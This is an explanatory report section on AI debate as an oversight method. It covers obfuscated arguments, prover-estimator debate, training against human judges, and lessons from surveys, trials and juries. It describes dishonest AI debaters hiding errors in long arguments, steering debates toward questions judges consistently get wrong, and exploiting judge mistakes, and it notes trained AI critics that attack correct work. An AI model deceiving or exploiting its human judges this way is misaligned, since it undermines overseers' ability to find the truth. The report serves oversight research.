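### Obfuscated arguments

Cross-examination does not help when a dishonest debater tells a consistent story and the error is too well hidden for anyone to find. Barnes called this the obfuscated arguments problem in 2020. The honest debater may know that the conclusion is false and still be unable to say which step is wrong.

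The prime-counting example shows how serious this is. Bob can expose Alice's false total only because he can tell which half count is wrong. Suppose instead that he knows the total is wrong but cannot tell which half contains the error. He has to guess, and he is right half the time. After forty rounds, the chance that he has followed the error all the way to a false number is

(1/2)⁴⁰ ≈ 1 in a trillion

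In nearly every debate, the judge would check a true statement and rule for Alice. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* shows that natural versions of debate that keep splitting a claim have this problem when the debaters have realistically limited computing power. Buhl and colleagues list a solution as one of the things a developer needs before relying on debate.

### Prover-estimator debate

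Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding obfuscation with prover-estimator debate*, propose a protocol in which the opponent no longer has to find the error. One debater, the prover, makes a claim. The other, the estimator, says how likely its parts are to be true. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, describe the steps:

1. The prover breaks its claim into smaller claims.
2. The estimator gives a probability for each of them.
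3. The prover picks the one on which it thinks the estimator is most wrong.
4. The prover breaks that claim down in turn, and the process continues until a claim is simple enough for a person to check.
5. The prover gains if it has exposed a bad estimate, and the estimator gains if its probabilities were accurate.

Suppose a dishonest prover offers an argument with 100 steps, one of which is false, and neither side can identify the false step. The estimator can give every step a probability of 99%. The prover cannot exploit these estimates because it can't locate the error either. If the conclusion needs every step to hold, and the estimator treats the steps as independent, the conclusion has a probability of 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The estimator can therefore rate the conclusion as more likely false than true without refuting any particular step.

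An honest prover would face the same doubts, so the protocol requires stable arguments, in which small changes in the probabilities of the steps do not overturn the conclusion. If a conclusion follows whenever at least 90 of the 100 steps hold, it remains almost certain when each step has a probability of 99%. Long mathematical proofs often lack this property, since a single false step can invalidate them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' guarantee is that honest provers gain on average and dishonest ones lose. It also depends on the estimator playing well and on the prover being able to break a true claim into parts that a person can check.

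Attempts to train models in this way have so far failed. Guan and Hou used models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, tiny by current standards, and questions about long stories. After training, the smaller claims were often unrelated to the larger ones, and the estimator's probabilities did not steadily improve. The models were probably too weak to play the game, and the experiment never got as far as testing hidden errors, so it is weak evidence about whether the protocol would work with stronger models.

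The protocol also assumes that people answer the final, simple questions correctly. If they make the same mistake every time, an estimator trained on their verdicts gets the highest reward by predicting that mistake. The prover chooses which claim to pursue, so it can lead the debate towards questions that people consistently get wrong.

### Training with human judges

None of the training results above comes from debaters whose rewards depended directly on people's verdicts. One likely reason is the time human judging takes. If a person needed ten minutes per debate, judging the 51,000 debates in a run by Wells and colleagues would take about 8,500 hours. A talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, describes a plan to train debaters on a human judge's confidence, while the judge learns from feedback on which verdicts were right.

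Arnesen and colleagues came closest to training debaters to persuade people, since their judge was a model that had learned from human verdicts. But a debater trained against such a model can exploit its errors in imitating people as well as the errors people make themselves. Human judges did well in the experiment by Khan and colleagues, but the speeches they read had been selected for persuading a model, and some of what persuaded the model may not have worked on people.

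A cheaper test would train debaters with a model as the judge, then ask people to judge debates from before and after training. If about 80% of verdicts were correct, roughly 770 verdicts from each stage would measure the change in accuracy with a margin of error of 4 percentage points, the size of the improvement that Arnesen and colleagues found. This would show whether arguments that persuade a model also mislead people, but not what debaters would learn if people decided the rewards.

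## How does a judge of AI debate differ from a political audience?

A judge of AI debate has less reason than a voter to give a biased answer, but may be no better at recognizing when a debater's answer is false. When researchers pay people to be accurate, part of the bias found in political surveys disappears. But mock jurors, who have a duty to be accurate and no side to defend, still struggle to tell good expert evidence from bad.

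### Paying for correct answers

People who answer a political survey usually gain nothing by being right. In *You Cannot be Serious*, Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015) paid a random group of respondents for each correct answer in two representative US surveys. The payment was $1 in the 2004 survey, which had 618 respondents, and $2 in the 2008 survey, which had 1,511. Each survey had five factual questions about economic conditions, such as the unemployment rate.

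George W. Bush, a Republican, was president in both years, so Republicans had a motive to make the economy sound better than it was, and Democrats had a motive to make it sound worse. The researchers measured bias as the percentage of answers that were wrong in favor of the person's party, minus the percentage that were wrong against it.

| Answers | Unpaid | Paid |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, suited own party | 39.6% | 34.8% |
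| Correct | 32.3% | 36.5% |
| Wrong, suited the other party | 28.1% | 28.7% |
| Bias, in percentage points | 11.5 | 6.1 |

Payment removed nearly half of the bias, although a drop this large is barely larger than chance would explain. In 2008, another group received no money but read that it was "really important" to answer accurately. Their bias was 3.4 points, compared with 3.8 for the paid group and 9.9 for people who got neither money nor the message. An appeal may work as well as money, but each group had only 200 to 250 people, so the differences are imprecise.

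John Bullock and colleagues (2015) ran similar experiments and found that payment narrowed the gap between the parties by slightly more than half on questions where they initially differed. The gap shrank further when people could also earn money by saying they did not know. Letting AI debate judges abstain could likewise reduce their need to fall back on a convenient guess.

In the unpaid group, people who knew more about politics gave more biased answers, but this link disappeared among those with a reason to be accurate. If more capable judges do tend to be more partisan, as Kahan and colleagues feared, clearly asking them to be accurate might prevent some of that bias.

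### Do payments change beliefs or only answers?

Suppose a Democrat overstates unemployment under Bush. There are several possible reasons:

- **Cheerleading:** the person knows the true rate and gives a worse one to make a political point.
- **Convenient guessing:** the person has no figure in mind and reasons that a Republican president must mean high unemployment.
- **Sincere error:** the person already believes the wrong figure.

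Payment can correct the first two. It makes cheerleading costly, and it gives someone who is guessing a reason to think about other evidence, such as whether friends have found work. It changes what the person believes only in the second case. Prior and colleagues could not separate the two effects. *Partisan Bias in Surveys*, a 2019 review, calls for much more research on the difference between beliefs people already hold and answers they construct on the spot.

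Some people do misreport what they believe. In 2017, Brian Schaffner and Samantha Luks showed Americans photographs of the crowds at Barack Obama's and Donald Trump's inaugurations and asked which was larger. About 15% of Republicans chose Trump's visibly smaller crowd, compared with 4% of Democrats. So many people are unlikely to have missed the difference.

Payment barely reduces other disagreements. PsyPost's *The partisan divide in factual beliefs is not just insincere political cheerleading* (2020) reports a study in which payment narrowed the factual divide only slightly and had no effect on which news sources people chose. After Trump's 2024 victory, Graham offered people $2 for correctly predicting economic conditions, because they couldn't look up the answers. According to PsyPost's *Expressive responding not to blame for partisan economic views after Trump win*, the gap between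 the parties was 0.38 standard deviations with payment and 0.44 without it. Graham and Yair (2023) found that people who said fraud had decided the 2020 election mostly seemed to mean it, though they note that people can answer sincerely and still have doubts.

Graham also reanalysed 44 US studies together and, according to PoliSciData's *Partisan Expressive Responding*, concluded that insincere or careless answers explain a modest part of partisan disagreement. When researchers encouraged accuracy or honesty, the gap between the parties fell on average from 19% of the answer scale to 14%. Payment reduced the gap by about a third. Simple requests and pledges reduced it much less, by about 2% of the scale, so the 2008 appeal's success was probably unusual.

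The dispute matters for democracy because a voter who only pretends to believe a falsehood can still act on the truth. *Expressive Survey Responding* (2022) finds limited evidence of such pretence. According to the paper, answers given for money may also reveal less about the loyalties that guide behaviour.

In AI debate, the judge's verdict determines the reward, so it matters little whether the judge was cheerleading or guessing. Sincere error is harder to fix because only the debaters' arguments can correct it. If Graham's average applied to judges, paying them would still leave about two thirds of the partisan gap.

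A stronger motive for the judge to be accurate can also help training without raising average accuracy. Suppose a judge is right 80% of the time when the truth is politically welcome and 60% when it is unwelcome. If a stronger motive halves this gap, the figures become 75% and 65%. Average accuracy stays at 70% if both kinds of question are equally common. But when the truth is unwelcome, which is when lying is rewarded most, the honest debater's average reward rises from 0.2 to 0.3, counting a win as 1 and a loss as −1.

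Developers cannot pay judges for being right about questions that nobody can check. They could mix in questions with known answers and pay for correct answers to those, provided judges could not tell which they were. Even then, judges might learn to guess what the developer believes. Researchers who pay survey participants also worry about this problem.

### Adversarial and inquisitorial trials

Courts resemble AI debate more closely than election campaigns do. In the adversarial system of Britain and the United States, opposing parties gather and present the evidence. The judge takes an active part in gathering evidence in the inquisitorial system, which is common in continental Europe, Japan and Latin America.

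The legal philosopher Lon Fuller argued that hearing two advocates protects decision makers from their own first impressions. John Thibaut, Laurens Walker and Allan Lind tested this in 1972 by having either two people, one for each side, or a single person present the facts of a case. Decision makers' prior bias affected their verdicts less when two people presented the facts.

This is encouraging for debates before judges who start with the wrong belief. But the single presenter was a poor stand-in for an inquisitorial judge, who can ask for evidence that neither side wants to produce. Michael Block and colleagues (2000) compared the procedures more directly. In their adversarial version, two parties controlled all the evidence and a referee stayed silent until the decision. In the inquisitorial version, the referee controlled the investigation and the parties were only witnesses.

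The party who deserved to lose, "Mr. Wrong", held a damaging secret. When the other party, "Mr. Right", knew nothing about it, the inquisitorial procedure exposed the secret more often and produced more accurate decisions. When Mr. Right had a clue about it, the adversarial procedure did better.

An opponent is most useful when it has some idea of what the other side is hiding, as when two copies of one AI model have read the same story. But if a debater has secretly planted a flaw in the code it is defending, its opponent might have no idea where to look. The judge might then do better to investigate with its own tools.

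In theory, an adversarial judge can also learn from a party's silence. Suppose a document that would help a party exists in half of all cases, and the party always produces it if they find it. If they would find an existing document 90% of the time, their silence lowers the probability that there is one from 50% to 9%. If they would find it half the time, the probability falls only to 33%. The judge therefore learns more from silence when the parties are better informed. Shin (1997), in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, argues that adversarial procedure is strictly better than inquisitorial procedure even when the arbitrator is, on average, as well informed as the two parties.

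People do not seem to achieve this advantage in practice. Block and Jeffrey Parker (2004) found that inquisitorial decisions were more accurate in cases where the decisive fact was never revealed. Adversarial decision makers also tended to split the disputed sum evenly. A similar habit would weaken AI debate when the reward depends on the judge's stated probability. If the evidence justified 90% confidence in the honest side but a cautious judge said 55%, the honest side's reward, on a scale from −1 to 1, would fall from 0.8 to 0.1.

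In other experiments, Cheryl Boudreau and Mathew McCubbins (2008) found that competition between two expert witnesses led the witnesses to tell the truth and improved decisions.

### When both sides try harder

Trials also show what can happen when persuasion depends on effort. Economists following Gordon Tullock model litigation as a contest in which both sides pay for their efforts whether they win or lose. In a simple version, the dispute is worth 1, the side with the larger total effort wins, and the side in the right starts with an advantage *r* between 0 and 1. If both sides choose their effort strategically, the side in the right wins with probability

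½(1 + *r*²)

The side in the right wins half the time when it has no advantage. An advantage of 0.2 raises its win rate only to 52%, and an advantage of 0.5 raises it to about 63%. Being right helps so little because the other side sometimes makes a large effort to overcome the advantage, and the side in the right cannot predict when.

If the rules forced both sides to make the same effort, any advantage would decide the case. Equal word limits bring AI debate closer to this situation. The model is only a rough guide, though, because AI debaters do not pay for effort as litigants do, and human judges make mistakes that the model leaves out.

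Cross-examination can also hurt the side that is right. *Cross-Examination* (Fluet and Lanzi, 2021) models two parties who gather information and choose what to disclose. In the model, letting each party attack the other makes decisions worse, because it too often makes the truth look false and gives both parties less reason to gather information. More information reaches the decision maker when a party's own advocate can question that party again after the attack. Similarly, in Wells and colleagues' training results, the critic did the most damage when the solver could not reply to its final attack.

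### Opposing experts before a jury

In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the US Supreme Court told judges to keep unreliable science out of trials. It expected cross-examination and contrary evidence to protect jurors from any that got through. That expectation is close to the premise of AI debate, because lay jurors would rely on one expert to expose another's mistakes.

Lora Levett and Margaret Bull Kovera (2008) tested the premise with a written trial transcript. They varied the quality of the research behind a defence expert's testimony, and whether the prosecution called no expert, an expert who did not discuss the defence expert's methods, or one who did.

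An opposing expert made jurors more likely to convict whether or not the defence expert's research was sound. Whether the opposing expert discussed the research methods made no difference. Jurors became more sceptical of both experts instead of learning to recognise flaws in the research.

The numbers below are invented to show the difference between general scepticism and recognising flaws. They assume that sound and unsound testimony are equally common:

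| Situation | Believe sound testimony | Believe unsound testimony | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No opposing expert | 60% | 60% | 50% |
| Jurors doubt everyone more | 40% | 40% | 50% |
| Jurors recognise the flaws | 60% | 20% | 70% |

Levett and Kovera's jurors fit the second row, as did the social media bystanders who doubted both true and false posts once someone disputed them. In AI debate, a judge who distrusts both debaters equally has to rely on prior beliefs, which is dangerous when those beliefs are wrong.

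In *Evaluating and improving the opposing expert safeguard against junk science*, Levett (2005) ran three further studies, set in a sexual harassment trial, a murder trial and a dispute about how suggestible children are. A conventional opposing expert again made jurors doubt all the experts. She also tried several improvements but concluded that they needed more testing.

In one experiment that appears more favourable, 155 mock jurors read invalid testimony about hair samples. A defence expert who explained the testimony's limits led to more not-guilty verdicts, while instructions from the judge had no effect. But the testimony was always invalid, so jurors who believed every criticism would have produced the same result.

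Jurors can learn to recognise flaws in scientific evidence if someone makes them easy to see. According to Kovera's review of this research in the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court*, an opposing expert helped jurors when a visual demonstration showed them a study's flaws and how these undermined its conclusion. A well-informed cross-examination helped them notice a missing control group, but not a poor measure or an unreliable psychological test. Perhaps recognising a poor measure takes more background knowledge than seeing that a control group is missing once someone points it out.

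Mock jurors read a fixed transcript and could not ask the experts anything. AI debate can allow questions and further replies, though these have seldom improved verdicts in experiments so far.

### Trained judges and lawyers

Using professionals as judges may not solve the problem. Kovera and Bradley McAuliff asked court judges whether they would admit a psychologist's testimony in a sexual harassment case. The psychologist relied on her own study of how sexually suggestive material affected men's behaviour towards women at work. In some versions the study was sound, and in others it lacked a control group or had another serious flaw. The quality of the study did not affect the judges' decisions. In a later experiment, judges were likely to admit the results of an intelligence test whether or not the test was reliable.

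Lawyers did no better with the materials from the sexual harassment case. Almost all (95%) said they would ask the court to exclude the testimony, and the quality of the study made no difference. They challenged the internal validity of the sound study as often as that of the flawed ones. Trained AI critics have shown the same tendency to attack correct work.

Legal experience does not prevent ordinary reasoning errors either. Chris Guthrie, Jeffrey Rachlinski and Andrew Wistrich (2007) gave trial judges in Florida three puzzles with tempting wrong answers. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people answer 10. On average, the judges solved just over one of the three puzzles.

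Many judges share mistakes like these, which makes judge hacking easier. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, list other influences on court decisions, including a defendant's demeanour and the judge's fatigue. A written debate removes the influence of demeanour, and fatigue, if it occurs at random, does less harm than a shared mistake.

### Four audiences compared

Jurors and AI debate judges both hear a structured dispute and have to reach a verdict, but a jury sits for one trial and seldom learns whether it was right. An AI debate judge may decide thousands of cases, and the debaters learn from its verdicts. Developers can include some cases with known answers to measure and correct the judge's mistakes.

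In the table, the last column compares the AI debate judge with a television audience.

| | Television audience | Bystander | Juror | AI debate judge | Effect on truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Question asked** | Who won? Whom do I support? | Is this post true? | Is the case proved? | Which answer is true? | Favours it |
| **Correct answer** | None for votes | Usually exists | Usually exists, often unknown | Exists for factual questions | Favours it |
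| **Stake in the outcome** | Often party loyalty | Sometimes group loyalty | Should have none | Usually none | Favours it |
| **Access to evidence** | Can search freely | Can search freely | Only what the court admits | Often only what debaters quote | Counts against it, less so if quotations are verified |
| **Feedback** | Little | Little | Almost none | Possible on test questions only | Favours it on test questions |
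| **Skill of persuaders** | Experienced politicians | Mostly ordinary users | Lawyers and paid experts | AI systems trained on the judge's verdicts | Counts against it unless the honest side benefits more |
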